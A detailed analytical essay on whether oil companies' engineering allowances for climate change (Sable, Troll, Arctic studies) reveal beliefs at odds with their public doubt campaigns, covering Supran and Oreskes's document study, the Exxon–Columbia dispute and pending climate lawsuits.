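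The merged company continued the series, publishing "Unsettled Science" in 2000 with a chart of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the western North Atlantic. Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist who had produced the data, called this use "very misleading", because one patch of ocean does not represent the planet and his results had no bearing on whether humans were changing the climate. In a 2004 advertisement, which Supran and Oreskes quote in their addendum, Exxon Mobil wrote that Europe's record heat the summer before "does not confirm a warming world", which is literally true of any single summer.

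### Speeches, a leaked plan and grants

Lee Raymond, Exxon's chief executive, was blunter than the advertisements. *Exxon Sowed Doubt About Climate Science for Decades by Stressing Uncertainty* (Hasemyer and Cushman, 2015), an Inside Climate News article, collects several of his speeches. In Detroit in 1996, Raymond called the evidence "inconclusive" on whether human activities were significantly affecting the climate. In Beijing in 1997, shortly before the Kyoto climate conference, he told the World Petroleum Congress that "the earth is cooler today than it was 20 years ago".

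That was false, and climate agencies later declared 1997 the warmest year on record. Sceptics often cited satellite readings of the air above the surface, which then seemed to show slight cooling since 1979. Raymond may have had these readings in mind, so the error doesn't prove he was lying.

He also told the Beijing audience it was "highly unlikely" that temperatures in the middle of the next century would be "significantly affected" by whether governments acted immediately or 20 years later. The Los Angeles Times quotes the sentence without the word "significantly", which makes the claim sound more absolute.

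Two years later, Raymond spoke of "completely unproven climate models" and "sheer speculation". Supran and Oreskes quote him as saying in 2002, after the merger, "We in ExxonMobil do not believe" that science had demonstrated the link between fossil fuels and warming. He claimed to speak for the whole company, including the scientists who had been publishing research on that link.

In 1998 a group that included Exxon's chief lobbyist, Randy Randol, and Joe Walker, a public relations man at the American Petroleum Institute, drew up a plan to weaken support for the Kyoto treaty. Someone leaked it to the New York Times. The group wrote that it was "not known for sure" whether the climate was changing or, if so, whether humans had any influence. It defined victory as the point when average citizens recognised these uncertainties and they became part of the "conventional wisdom". *Smoke and Fumes*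 (Muffett and Feit 2017), a report for the Center for International Environmental Law, quotes another of the plan's conditions for victory in its epigraph, that people promoting the treaty on the existing science should appear "out of touch with reality".

The plan is strong evidence of what its drafters wanted the public to think, but weaker evidence of what they believed themselves, because a sincere sceptic could have written much of it. It also doesn't show how much of the campaign went ahead.

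Exxon also lobbied officials directly. According to Hasemyer and Cushman, in 2001 Randol asked the new Bush administration to replace Michael MacCracken, who ran the government's climate research office, and three colleagues, or at least to keep them out of decisions. A year later Brian Flannery sent the White House a paper in which the company complained of the IPCC's "all-too-apparent bias" towards playing down uncertainty. In a 1985 government report, Flannery and Marty Hoffert had projected up to 6°C of warming by 2100. A modeller can expect warming and still think others overconfident, but Flannery knew well that the uncertainty included very bad outcomes.

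The largest known sum went to outside groups. The Los Angeles Times reported that the foundation of Exxon, later Exxon Mobil, gave more than $15 million from 1998 to 2005 to organisations that questioned climate science. That was an average of about $1.9 million a year, more than the coalition's peak annual revenue. In 2004, the foundation gave more than $200,000 to the Frontiers of Freedom Institute, which supported the work of Willie Soon, a prominent sceptic.

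Anyone who infers from spending on a higher deck that a company believed in warming would also have to infer from its grants to sceptics that it didn't. Neither inference is safe. A company that expected serious warming would also expect strict regulation, so it had as much reason to fund sceptics as a company that thought the warming claims were mistaken. The grants are therefore about equally likely whichever the company believed, and they mainly show that it wanted to avoid limits on fossil fuels.

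### What Supran and Oreskes counted

Supran and Oreskes classified 187 documents from 1977 to 2014 to test whether a few damning quotations from decades of company papers were typical. They were responding to Exxon Mobil's challenge to its critics to read the documents and make up their own minds, as they recalled in Harvard University's *What Exxon Mobil Didn't Say about Climate Change*.

The sample contained 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications such as conference papers and speeches, and 36 advertisements from the New York Times. One of the two researchers read each document's abstract, introduction and conclusion, and skimmed or read the rest. That researcher recorded whether the document acknowledged that warming was real and human-caused, expressed doubt about this, did both or took no position. Separate codes recorded whether it described warming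 as serious and whether it expressed doubt that the problem could be solved. As a check, both researchers independently coded 36 of the documents, and they agreed on the overall position on human-caused warming in 89% of cases.

They also tried to separate reasonable doubt from unreasonable doubt. They counted doubt that the world was warming as reasonable in anything published up to 1990, and doubt that humans were responsible as reasonable in anything up to 1995, because the IPCC first reached those conclusions in those years. The table gives the results for human-caused warming, as percentages of the documents that took a position.

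| Type of document | Took a position | Acknowledged it | Most of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 47 of 72 | 83% | Mixed, 11% |
| Other publications | 35 of 47 | 66% | Mixed, 17%; doubt, 17% |
| Internal | 20 of 32 | 80% | Reasonable doubt, 15% |
| Internal, no doubt excused | 18 of 32 | 17% | Mixed, 61%; doubt, 22% |
| Advertisements | 26 of 36 | 12% | Doubt, 81% |

The fourth row matters for the question of belief because, without the allowance for reasonable doubt, most of the internal documents both acknowledged warming and expressed doubt about it. In a 1982 briefing, for example, Exxon's staff estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 1.3 to 3.1°C, but also wrote that there was no unambiguous evidence that warming had begun. Excusing such remarks is fair when judging whether the company followed the science, but it hides how unsure its staff were.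 People often cite the 80% figure, which includes the allowance, as if the staff had privately accepted human-caused warming without reservation.

Nearly all the internal documents also date from before 1990, while most of the advertisements expressing doubt came later. The peer-reviewed papers from the late 1990s and early 2000s, however, contradicted advertisements from the same years. One scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, co-wrote 52 of the 72 papers, so they show the views of a small group. Many acknowledged human-caused warming only implicitly, by taking it as a premise for research on something else, such as storing carbon in the ocean. A writer can accept a premise without believing it, but Kheshgi also contributed to the IPCC's 1995 and 2001 reports, which stated the human influence openly.

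Of the advertisements that took a position on whether warming would be serious, 62% expressed doubt. Supran and Oreskes call the difference between all four types of document on this question significant, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time, which misses the usual 5% standard. The contrast was much clearer on whether the problem could be solved. Doubt about this appeared in 64% of all the advertisements, 9% of the internal documents and 3% of the peer-reviewed papers.

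Supran and Oreskes concluded that Exxon Mobil had misled the public about climate research but had not suppressed it. Half of the company's peer-reviewed papers had 21 or fewer citations, which suggests perhaps a few hundred readers each, while its advertisements reached millions.

### The argument over the study

ExxonMobil first objected that a few sentences in two of the advertisements undercut the findings. In *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (2017), Oreskes and Supran replied that they had included both advertisements in the study and accused the company of cherry-picking.

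Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor at Cleveland State University, made a more substantial critique in a report that Exxon Mobil filed in a Texas court in March 2018. She argued that coders should be at arm's length from the research and ideally shouldn't know its purpose. In this study, the investigators had done the coding themselves, and Oreskes had already tweeted in 2015 that "of course" Exxon had deliberately misled the public. Neuendorf also objected to the choice of documents and to the treatment of Exxon and Mobil as one company, according to Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*. Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change* adds her complaint that the study had no data on how the public received the advertisements.

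Vijay Swarup, an Exxon Mobil vice-president, cited Neuendorf's review in a formal comment on the study and added that the study had covered less than 3% of the available advertisements. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, answered that at most 4% of the advertisements took any position on climate change, so a study of the subject had to focus on a few of them. They also pointed out that Swarup had not mentioned that the company had paid Neuendorf to help it fight lawsuits, though she had disclosed the payment in her report.

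Supran and Oreskes responded to the complaint about sampling by searching newspaper archives, where they found 1,448 advertisements. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on human-caused warming, 72% expressed doubt. They describe this as strengthening their result. The share was lower than the original 81%, but the wider search makes it much harder to attribute the finding to a biased selection. From 2005 the advertisements mostly acknowledged warming, though nearly always indirectly, by discussing how to cut emissions.

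Supran and Oreskes never fully answered the objection about coders. Student assistants helped sort the new advertisements by relevance, but the two again judged the positions themselves, and their high rate of agreement shows only that two people with similar views read the documents alike. But they published quotations to support every classification, and they report that Exxon Mobil has not disputed any of them. Bias would have had to affect most of the advertisements to produce a gap between 12% and 80%. The more serious limit is that journalists and the company had selected nearly all the internal documents, so the 80% can't be an estimate for everything in Exxon's files.

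Neuendorf was right that counting words can't show what readers believed. The original study cited an experiment in which reading an Exxon Mobil advertisement changed how much importance people gave certain issues, but that doesn't show the advertisement deceived them.

The company has also attacked the researchers' motives. Company spokesman Casey Norton complained in Scientific American's *Exxon Mobil’s Messaging Shifted Blame for Warming to Consumers* that Oreskes was on retainer with a law firm that represented many of the plaintiffs suing oil companies. Such a retainer, like Exxon Mobil's payment to Neuendorf, is a good reason to check the classifications.

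The reply also included new evidence about Mobil. In a 1983 status report, its staff described theories in which doubled carbon dioxide would warm the world by 3 to 6°F (1.7 to 3.3°C). If those estimates were right, they wrote, the sea could rise by 15 to 20 feet. They noted "considerable scientific uncertainty" and warned that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. Mobil therefore knew of the risk, including a possible rise far larger than the half-metre at Sable, long before its advertisements on the subject.

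### The statements beside the engineering

None of these counts compares the advertisements with a platform or a pipeline. The table does so for the main statements.

| Public statement | Engineering or planning | Same firm? | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobil, 1997: too uncertain for mandates | Sable, 1996 | Yes | No |
| Coalition, 1995: sea-level rise is speculation | Sable, 1996 | Mobil was a member | In emphasis |
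| Raymond, 1997: delay makes little difference | Imperial's advice, to 1992 | Parent and affiliate | No |
| Raymond, 1999: models "completely unproven" | Imperial's studies, 1986–1992 | Parent and affiliate | Partly |
| Raymond, 2002: fossil fuel link not shown | Mackenzie plans, 2000s | Parent and affiliate | Not directly |
| Coalition, 1995: sea-level rise is speculation | Troll, 1989 | Sister of a member | In emphasis |

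Mobil wrote both the Sable specifications and the 1997 advertisement, but this is one of the easiest pairs to reconcile. Its managers could buy a cheap allowance against a modest risk and still oppose costly cuts in emissions. Their critics could reply that society should hedge as the engineers did. In a 1998 publication that Supran and Oreskes quote, the company's side considered that comparison with insurance and answered that Kyoto was too expensive a form of it. This is an argument about price and requires no hidden belief about the climate, whether or not the costs were as high as they claimed.

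The coalition's statement on sea level is harder to reconcile with Sable. Mobil belonged to the coalition, which described the rise as speculation, yet a year later Mobil's project documents gave an "estimated" rise of half a metre. But designers also allow for speculative dangers, and the coalition was mainly disputing the collapse of polar ice, without which the sea could still rise half a metre. Whatever Mobil's engineers were doing, the statement misled readers by leaving out that seawater expands as it warms.

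Raymond's claim that a 20-year delay would hardly matter is a reason to build higher. An executive who thought no policy could change the climate of 2050 would want the company's structures to survive whatever warming was coming.

His attack on the models is much harder to reconcile with Imperial's use of two of them to plan for the Arctic. "Sheer speculation" implies that the models were useless even for planning, whereas it is sensible to plan with a model that is only unproven. The comparison is weakened because Imperial was an affiliate and its studies were seven years old by the time of the speech. Exxon's own research is a stronger comparison, because the company's scientists published temperature projections both before and after the speech.

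By the time of the Mackenzie hearings, the public dispute had moved to the cause of warming. An Imperial engineer accepted that warming was happening, while Raymond denied that anyone had shown fossil fuels to be responsible. Both could have been sincere, because frozen ground thaws whatever causes the warming. The research is again better evidence against Raymond, since Kheshgi had helped to write the IPCC's 2001 report, which attributed most of the previous 50 years' warming to human activities.

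Shell's case doesn't fit the idea of a secret belief, because it announced the Troll change and the reason for it before any Shell company joined the coalition. In 1991 it also released a film about global warming, *Climate of Concern*. In *This 1991 Shell documentary on climate still holds up well*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey calls the film's treatment of the science "exemplary" and writes that Shell made the case for action very well. A company trying to hide its fears would hardly have made such a film. A few years later, Shell Oil was helping to pay for the coalition, which played down the same danger, so it is fair to accuse the Shell companies of contradicting each other in public.

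*Is Climate Change Occurring* (Langcake, 1995), a paper from Shell's offices in The Hague, took a cautious position between those of the film and the coalition. Langcake wrote that the signal of human influence would probably become clearer if the models were right. Asked when scientists would detect it and attribute it beyond doubt, he answered "we do not know". He also found evidence of an increase in extreme weather "remarkably absent", a year after Europipe's engineers had warned of more frequent storms. That finding concerned the past century, so he could have endorsed the engineers' precautions for the next 50 years without contradicting his paper.

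## How engineers and spokesmen explained the work

In 2015 reporters asked engineers, executives and spokesmen to explain decisions that were often more than 20 years old. Their answers can supply the reasons that specifications usually leave out, but they are weaker evidence than documents from the time. By 2015 it was well known that the Arctic had warmed, so people could easily misremember having expected it. Retired engineers may feel loyal to old colleagues, and spokesmen have to consider legal risk. By November 2015 New York's attorney general was investigating whether Exxon Mobil had misled investors about climate risk. An insider's account is most useful when it goes against the speaker's interest or matches something written at the time.

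### The companies' defence

Alan Jeffers, Exxon Mobil's media relations manager, said that designers of big projects routinely plan for many risks, likely and unlikely. He told the Los Angeles Times that there was "nothing inconsistent" in managing possible environmental risks while speaking publicly about the limits of the science. William O'Keefe, the former chairman of the Global Climate Coalition, said that companies "always take into account a range of possible outcomes" before investing billions, and that they had not dismissed the possibility of more warming.

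The defence is strongest when it compares costs, because a higher deck can be worth buying even when the probability is too low to justify expensive emission cuts. O'Keefe said coalition members were certain that compulsory cuts would raise unemployment and energy prices and lower the American standard of living.

However, O'Keefe's version requires much more confidence in economic forecasts than in climate forecasts, though both depend on models. It also accounts only for statements that the science was uncertain. If the companies were seriously planning for a range of outcomes, Lee Raymond had little excuse for telling Exxon's shareholders that climate projections were often "sheer speculation".

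Jeffers claimed more in *A Story on Climate Change, Exxon Mobil and Columbia University*, a Diane Rehm Show radio discussion broadcast on 3 December 2015. He said the groups that Exxon had supported around the time of Kyoto "talked about economics" and "were not scientific groups". That can't be true of all the company's grants, because in 2004 its foundation gave money to an institute that supported the climate sceptic Willie Soon. Jeffers's claim that the company had paid for climate modelling at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is more credible, although a company can fund a new model because it distrusts the existing ones.

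Neela Banerjee of Inside Climate News also misstated Jeffers's view on the programme. She said he had called it obvious that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels raises temperatures, and that Raymond had said the opposite. Jeffers had called it obvious only that burning fossil fuels adds carbon to the air, and had described the effect on the climate as the difficult question. But in his answer to Banerjee, Jeffers left out most of what Raymond had said, claiming that Raymond had merely pointed out other large sources of carbon dioxide.

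### Competitors and storms

Brian Flannery, who advised Exxon on climate science from 1980 to 2011, gave a more commercial reason for studying how warming would affect the company. "If you don't do it, and your competitors do, you're at a loss," he told the Los Angeles Times. Ken Croasdale, who led the Arctic studies at Exxon's affiliate Imperial Oil, said that a company like Exxon "should be a little bit ahead of the game". Jeffers described rising seas as just one of a wide range of scenarios that researchers considered. Flannery's remark implies that ignoring the subject could have cost Exxon money, which could happen only if there was a real chance of warming. Still, a company may copy its rivals' research without forming a view of its own.

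Exxon Mobil declined to say what it had done about its researchers' warnings. According to Flannery, it strengthened its facilities largely through routine maintenance. If so, historians may find no separate budget for adapting to warming, even if the company did a lot of it. But such maintenance is almost worthless as evidence of belief, because a crew will level a building when the ground under it sinks, whatever the managers think about the climate.

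Chris Graham, Shell's chief offshore engineer at the time, said that rising seas and bigger waves were "really showing" in the late 1980s and early 1990s and that Shell took them seriously. Bob Bea, an offshore engineer who worked for Shell and the engineering firm Bechtel, recalled that "the tipoff to there being changes came from hurricanes". Storms battered the North Atlantic and the Gulf of Mexico in those years, and engineers wondered whether climate change was responsible.

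Graham's account is the best testimony that people in charge of Shell's platforms thought the climate was already changing. It also fits the reason Shell gave in 1989 for raising the Troll platform, so he can't have invented it all with hindsight. But he could hardly have seen from a platform that the sea was rising, because it had risen only a centimetre or two a decade and the waves were many metres high. He was probably thinking of published measurements.

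Bea's recollection is harder to support. A 1995 paper from Shell's offices found no sign that extreme weather had increased. In the mid-2000s the American Petroleum Institute began paying for research into how climate change affected hurricanes in the Gulf, so the industry still considered the question open. Bea was also speaking ten years after Hurricane Katrina, when many people had come to connect hurricanes with warming.

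If storms did prompt the changes, the higher deck is weaker evidence of belief in climate forecasts. An engineer who has just seen waves bigger than expected will want more clearance even if they think the bad weather is part of a natural cycle. The evidence connecting Shell's precautions with climate change would then come much more from Graham's and Bea's words than from the deck.

### Three engineers' emails

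Engineers were less guarded among themselves. In October 2015, Croasdale exchanged emails with two other engineers, a few days after the first Los Angeles Times article described his Arctic research. The US House Oversight Committee later released the emails.

Croasdale told Peter Noble, a consultant on offshore and Arctic technology, that he was "in damage control mode with ExxonMobil". He was annoyed with Sara Jerving, one of the reporters, who he said had told him she was researching the history of Arctic operations in Canada. He acknowledged everything she quoted "was in the public record" but complained she had "put a negative spin on it".

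Croasdale objected to what the article implied, not to its quotations. If the article had misquoted him, he would probably have said so to a friend. His email therefore supports the newspaper's facts but casts doubt on its suggestion that the work was hidden.

Noble agreed about the spin. He saw no inconsistency between Croasdale's remarks in 1991, when people knew little about climate change, and Exxon Mobil's position in 2015, when he thought they still knew little. That made him more sceptical than the company he was defending. Seven weeks later, Jeffers told Diane Rehm's listeners that Exxon Mobil believed fossil fuels were increasing the risk of climate change and had supported a carbon tax since 2009.

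Dan Masterson, whose Arctic career went back to the 1970s, thought the article was "not that bad", considering that journalists had written it. He considered it unclear whether people had caused the warming or it was part of much longer natural changes. He thought the warming was natural, and that Exxon's executives had been right to call the science murky.

Someone with Masterson's views could design a pipeline for thawing ground without contradicting them. Suppose a third of Arctic engineers agreed with him about the cause of warming but followed the same design practices as everyone else. An observer who learned that a project allowed for warming should still think that about a third of its engineers agreed with him. The allowance is evidence that they thought warming was possible, but not that they blamed fossil fuels.

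The cause of the warming matters to anyone forecasting the next 50 years. If the warming is natural, a doubling of carbon dioxide is no reason to expect it to continue. Croasdale's team based its forecasts on that doubling, so its studies are better evidence of a view about the cause than a pipeline is. The team could still have accepted the assumption for planning without fully believing it.

None of these emails shows what the three men thought around 1990. The newspaper's account of Imperial's climate research doesn't mention Noble or Masterson, and people consoling a friend tend to agree with him. But the men had little reason to repeat the company's position in private, so they probably meant what they wrote. Experience of the Arctic evidently didn't convince every engineer that people were warming the planet, and it would be a mistake to assume that everyone who built for a warmer climate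 believed it.

### Exxon Mobil's complaint to Columbia

On 20 November 2015, Kenneth Cohen, Exxon Mobil's vice-president for public affairs, sent a six-page complaint about the first two articles to Lee Bollinger, the president of Columbia University. Cohen had himself directed part of the company's campaign against climate science in the 1990s, according to Quartz's *Columbia University dean says ExxonMobil’s ethics allegations against the school are false*.

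Cohen accused the reporters of breaking Columbia's research policy, which forbids researchers from manipulating material or omitting results. He wrote that they had ignored passages in which company scientists recognised that the science was still developing. Jeffers told the Columbia Journalism Review that he had looked for "an asterisk" exempting the journalism school from the policy and found none. Steve Coll, the school's dean, argued that journalistic standards should apply instead.

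Coll answered Cohen on 1 December in a letter of the same length. The table gives the main points, mostly as Inside Climate News reported them.

| Cohen's complaint | Coll's reply |
|---|---|
| Susanne Rust, who led the project, gave the company one day to answer questions about one article | She sent specific questions a month ahead; staff promised answers, but two weeks later sent only a general statement |
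| Rust said her project would differ from Inside Climate News's, yet it reached similar conclusions, which suggested collusion | The collusion was "entirely an invention" |
| Jerving posed as an Arctic researcher | Her emails requesting interviews consistently identified her as a journalist |
| The reporters misread a 1989 presentation to Exxon's board as a plan to mislead the public | It began with uncertainty, but went on to list much that scientists could estimate reliably |
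| The articles did not disclose funding from opponents of fossil fuels | The funders had no control over the work, and Exxon Mobil also paid for research at Columbia |

The emails help in assessing Cohen's complaint about Jerving. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Columbia University Deliberately ‘Distorted’ Docs, Interviews To Smear Exxon On Global Warming*, a sympathetic account of the letter, quotes his allegation in full. He wrote that people quoted in the article said Jerving had mentioned neither the journalism school nor the possibility of a newspaper story. But Masterson's email included his diary entry for 25 March 2015, which describes her as a postgraduate journalism student at Columbia who would "write it up".

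The House Oversight Committee announced in *Oversight Committee Releases New Documents Showing Big Oil's Greenwashing Campaign* (2022) that company documents proved the allegations against the student and her instructor false. Masterson's diary does contradict the claim that Jerving hid her connection with the journalism school, at least from him, though the article didn't quote him. The rest of the allegation has more support. Masterson wrote that Jerving never mentioned the article or the group behind it. Croasdale couldn't recall her mentioning them either, and said that if she had, he might have refused to see her or set conditions. Reporters don't owe their sources a summary of a story they haven't yet written. Because Croasdale didn't know what the story would be about, he was probably more candid in the interview than in what he wrote later while doing damage control.

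Both sides had a point about the 1989 presentation. Coll's examples of what scientists could estimate included future levels of carbon dioxide, but a scientist can be confident about those and still unsure how much warming they will cause. Jeffers told Rehm that the presentation was "very strong on the uncertainties" and came six or seven years before the IPCC found a discernible human influence on the climate. That is a fair defence of what Exxon said in 1989, but it doesn't justify what the company was still saying in 1999, after the IPCC's finding.

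Coll's defence was weakest on the funding. He told the Columbia Journalism Review that money from advocacy groups could create "an appearance issue", but called the disclosure adequate. The magazine, which was taking money from another Rockefeller organisation for its own climate coverage, found his letter convincing on several crucial points but described the late disclosure as "botched".

Cohen ended his letter by asking to discuss "possible remedies" and by mentioning the company's "numerous and productive relationships" with Columbia. Many readers took this as a threat to withdraw funding. McCauley's *Exxon Targets Journalists Who Exposed Massive Climate Change Cover-Up* gives the sums for 2014 as about $219,000 in matching gifts, $9,000 in direct grants and $25,000 for an energy policy centre, small amounts for such a wealthy university. In Folkenflik's *ExxonMobil, Columbia University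 Clash Over Student Journalists' Reports* (2015), Coll called the company's conduct "a kind of harassment". Jeffers denied that the letter contained a threat and said the company's relationships with Columbia were unaffected.

The Los Angeles Times reviewed the complaint and called the articles "accurate, fair and balanced", according to TheWrap's *Columbia Journalism Dean Fires Back At ExxonMobil*. Jeffers told Quartz that the company stood by its letter.

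In private, though, at least one communications adviser at Exxon Mobil saw the dispute much as Coll did. *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak* (2024), a report by Democratic staff of the House Oversight and Senate Budget Committees, quotes the adviser's email from December 2015. The adviser wrote that the company didn't "dispute much of what these stories report", and was frustrated that journalists had interpreted the facts so negatively. The email makes it hard to defend Cohen's description of the articles as "inaccurate".

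The staff report goes too far in treating the email as an admission that the journalists' findings were right. A person can accept that the documents are genuine and still reject the journalists' conclusions from them. The adviser was also almost certainly writing about the autumn articles, not the one on Sable and Troll, which appeared on the last day of that month.

In their report, the staff read even more into an exchange from January 2016. An adviser suggested that a draft opinion piece say "working against climate science" instead of "working against climate policies". A media relations manager replied that Inside Climate News had accused the company first of one and then of the other. The manager wrote that either wording would do, "since they were both true at one time or another". The staff thought this appeared to affirm that the company knew it had deceived people. But the manager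 may only have meant that each phrase had once accurately described the accusation, which fits the rest of the reply at least as well. After the committee's 2022 release, the company's spokesman Todd Spitler had complained that it was "recasting well intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign, according to The Hill's *House Dems release documents showing oil industry digging in*. A similar complaint about this email would be reasonable.

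## What courts have made of firms' preparations

Lawyers in a lawsuit can demand a company's documents and question its employees under oath, which reporters and historians can't do. Many US states, cities and counties have sued oil companies for misleading the public about climate change, and some of their complaints cite the platforms and Arctic plans as evidence of what the companies knew. Most rulings so far have decided which court should hear a case or whether it may go ahead, so judges have said little about the engineering.

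### The raised platform as an allegation

In July 2017 San Mateo County, California, sued Exxon Mobil, Shell, Chevron and other producers over damage from rising seas. The county's law firm, Sher Edling, argues in its *Complaint* (2017) that the companies' "acts and omissions evidence their internal acknowledgement of the reality of sea level rise". Its examples are higher or stronger platforms, and patents for Arctic ships and drilling equipment.

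The lawyers quote more of the Sable sentence than the Los Angeles Times did, and they name its source, the project's Environmental Impact Statement. The half-metre "may be assumed for the proposed project life (25 years)", so whoever chose the figure is unlikely to have had a longer period in mind. The companies wrote the document for the officials who had to approve the project, so it is hard to call the sentence an internal acknowledgement. It is also hard to call Stephen Lonergan's study of the Mackenzie valley for Imperial internal, since the lawyers cite it from a 1989 journal article.

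Citing a New York Times report from December 1989, they also write that Shell expected the extra three to six feet on its Troll platform to cost as much as $40 million, about 1.3% of the $3 billion project. This supports the earlier estimate that the extra height was cheap. They put the platform's expected life at about 70 years. At the highest rate the IPCC projected in 1990, the sea would rise 70 centimetres in that time, less than the smallest addition Shell considered.

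The lawyers also state that Shell's contractors carried out the change. They cite the same 1989 article, which can't show what anyone built because it appeared more than a year before Norske Shell ordered the platform's base.

The patents are the weakest of the examples. Exxon patented an icebreaking cargo ship in 1973, four years before James Black briefed its management committee on climate science. In 1974 Chevron patented a drilling platform that could withstand moving ice. The lawyers present these as preparations for an Arctic that warming would open up. But a company that expected the ice to retreat would have less use for an icebreaker, so the patents are at least as likely to have come from companies that expected the ice to stay.

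Nine years later, Brulle, Franta and colleagues (2026) made a similar argument to the US Supreme Court in *Brief of Amici Curiae*, supporting Boulder, Colorado, in its suit against Exxon Mobil and the Canadian oil company Suncor. The signatories, who include Naomi Oreskes and Geoffrey Supran, write that Exxon Mobil designed Europipe and Sable for a changing climate decades before it publicly acknowledged many of the same risks.

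Their summary is less precise than the documents. It says the Europipe papers acknowledge "the likelihood" of rising seas and more frequent severe storms, but omits that the engineers called the change in storms a "most uncertain parameter". It also attributes Mobil's and Imperial's work in 1996 to Exxon Mobil. Suncor owned no share of either project, so this evidence concerns only one of the two defendants.

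Each side also quotes selectively from a 1981 memo by Roger Cohen, an Exxon research director. Brulle and colleagues cite his warning that the company's energy scenario could prove "catastrophic" for much of humanity. Exxon Mobil's lawyers quote his remark that the best guess for 2030 was "well short of catastrophic". Cohen was distinguishing the likely effects by 2030 from what might follow later.

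The companies have mostly answered such allegations in general terms. Exxon Mobil's spokesman Alan Jeffers gave the most direct reply in 2016, when he said it was "not a credible thesis" that the company had "definitive knowledge" of human-induced climate change before the world's scientists. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pressure on Exxon Over Climate Change Intensifies With New Documents* reproduces his statement. When ExxonMobil tried to move a Massachusetts suit to federal court, its lawyers attacked the state's motives instead. Their *Notice of Removal* (2020) called the case the product of a "multi-year plan" by plaintiffs' lawyers, climate activists and special interests.

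### How much knowledge the law requires

Jeffers's reply would be a good answer to a charge that Exxon was certain of warming and hid it, but many of the legal claims require proof of much less. Requirements vary from state to state, so the table gives the usual ones in simplified form.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove about the firm's state of mind | Value of a design allowance as evidence |
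|---|---|---|
| Negligent failure to warn | It knew or should have known of the danger | Good |
| Public nuisance from promoting a product, in California | It actually knew of the hazard | Moderate |
| Consumer deception, in Massachusetts | Often nothing, if the statement was misleading | Slight |
| Fraud | It knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true | Weak |

An allowance for higher seas in a platform's design is most useful for proving negligence, because a company knows of the danger whether it puts the chance of a rise at 10% or 90%. A plaintiff hardly needs this evidence for the years after 1990, though, because anyone could read the IPCC's report from that year.

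American courts usually treat what employees learn in the course of their work as the company's knowledge. In a negligence case, the Sable allowance could count against Mobil even if no director had seen it. For fraud, many courts look for a particular person who made or approved the statement and knew it was false. In those courts, the allowance would be weak evidence that Mobil's 1997 advertisement was fraudulent unless someone who approved the advertisement knew about the allowance.

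Exxon Mobil took on Mobil's legal liabilities in the 1999 merger, but US law doesn't normally hold it liable for Imperial's conduct just because it owns most of Imperial's shares.

### Suncor v. Boulder and the other suits

The city and county of Boulder sued in 2018 over floods, wildfires, drought and damage to public infrastructure. In May 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court ruled that federal law did not block their claims. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the majority expressed no opinion on the claims' "ultimate viability". Two justices dissented, partly because they thought the federal government's control of foreign affairs ruled out the international part of the case.

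The companies took the case to the US Supreme Court, which heard arguments on 5 October 2026 and had not ruled by early December. Ballotpedia's *Suncor Energy Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County* lists two questions before the justices, one of which is whether federal law precludes state-law claims for injuries caused by the effect of interstate and international emissions on the global climate. If it does, a Colorado court can't award damages for those injuries, however strong the evidence.

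The other question is whether the Supreme Court has jurisdiction to hear the case. It can normally review only a state court's final judgment, and the Colorado courts haven't yet held a trial.

Neither question depends on what the companies believed, so federal law could bar a suit against a company that had lied or allow one against a company that had been sincere. Brulle and colleagues acknowledge in their brief that no court has yet decided the merits of Boulder's claims.

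Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, thought the outcome was still open after the arguments. Justice Samuel Alito recused himself, leaving eight justices. If they split evenly, the Colorado ruling will stand, but it won't bind other states. If Boulder wins, the case will go back to Colorado, where the companies could still contest every allegation about what they knew.

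According to Kusnetz (2026), in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, the decision could determine whether more than two dozen similar claims proceed. If the companies win, many of those claims might end before any jury considers the platforms. Suits limited to deceptive advertising would have a better chance of surviving, because they don't ask for compensation for a changed climate.

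The table shows how far some of the other cases have got. It draws on the Climate Litigation Database's *District of Columbia v. Exxon Mobil Corp*, the Vermont Superior Court's *Entry Regarding Motion* (2026) and the Manufacturers' Accountability Project's *MAP Case Tracker* (2026), which an industry group compiles.

| Suit | Filed | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Honolulu v. Sunoco and others | March 2020 | In state court; the US Supreme Court declined to intervene in January 2025 |
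| District of Columbia v. Exxon Mobil and others | 2020 | Judge granted the District's motion to compel discovery, May 2026 |
| Vermont v. Exxon Mobil and others | 2021 | Dispute over a protective order, June 2026 |
| Maine v. BP and others | November 2024 | Federal judge sent it back to state court in 2025 and refused a stay in January 2026 |

Historians may learn more from discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, than from the verdicts. Discovery can uncover messages in which managers discuss a forecast or explain a design, which the published record mostly lacks.

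### The Massachusetts documents

The Massachusetts attorney general sued Exxon Mobil in October 2019, accusing it of deceiving consumers and investors, and in June 2021 a state judge refused to dismiss the case. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Commonwealth v. Exxon Mobil Corp*, the judge found that the state had plausibly alleged deliberate misrepresentation. Judges assume at that stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the misrepresentation happened.

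The state filed the new documents in April 2026, but they became widely known in October. Exxon Mobil had asked the court to limit the topics on which the state could question its witnesses. *Exxon Rips Mass. AG For Greenwash 'Fishing Expedition'* (Manganis, 2026) reports the company's complaint that the state wanted to ask about hundreds of topics, some going back nearly 50 years. The state submitted the documents to show that its questions were relevant, so they are one side's selection.

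One is a 1992 paper, "Climate Change Impacts on Northern Offshore Petroleum Operations". In *New documents show just how much Exxon knew*, Regunberg and David Arkush (2026) quote its conclusion that offshore operations would become "easier and less costly" if the ice became less severe "as predicted", and treat this as proof of a sophisticated private understanding of global warming.

The paper adds little to what the reporters found in 2015. Imperial's Ken Croasdale told an audience the same thing in 1992, but advised the company not to invest on that basis. The quoted sentence is also conditional, so its author may not have been confident that the ice would thin.

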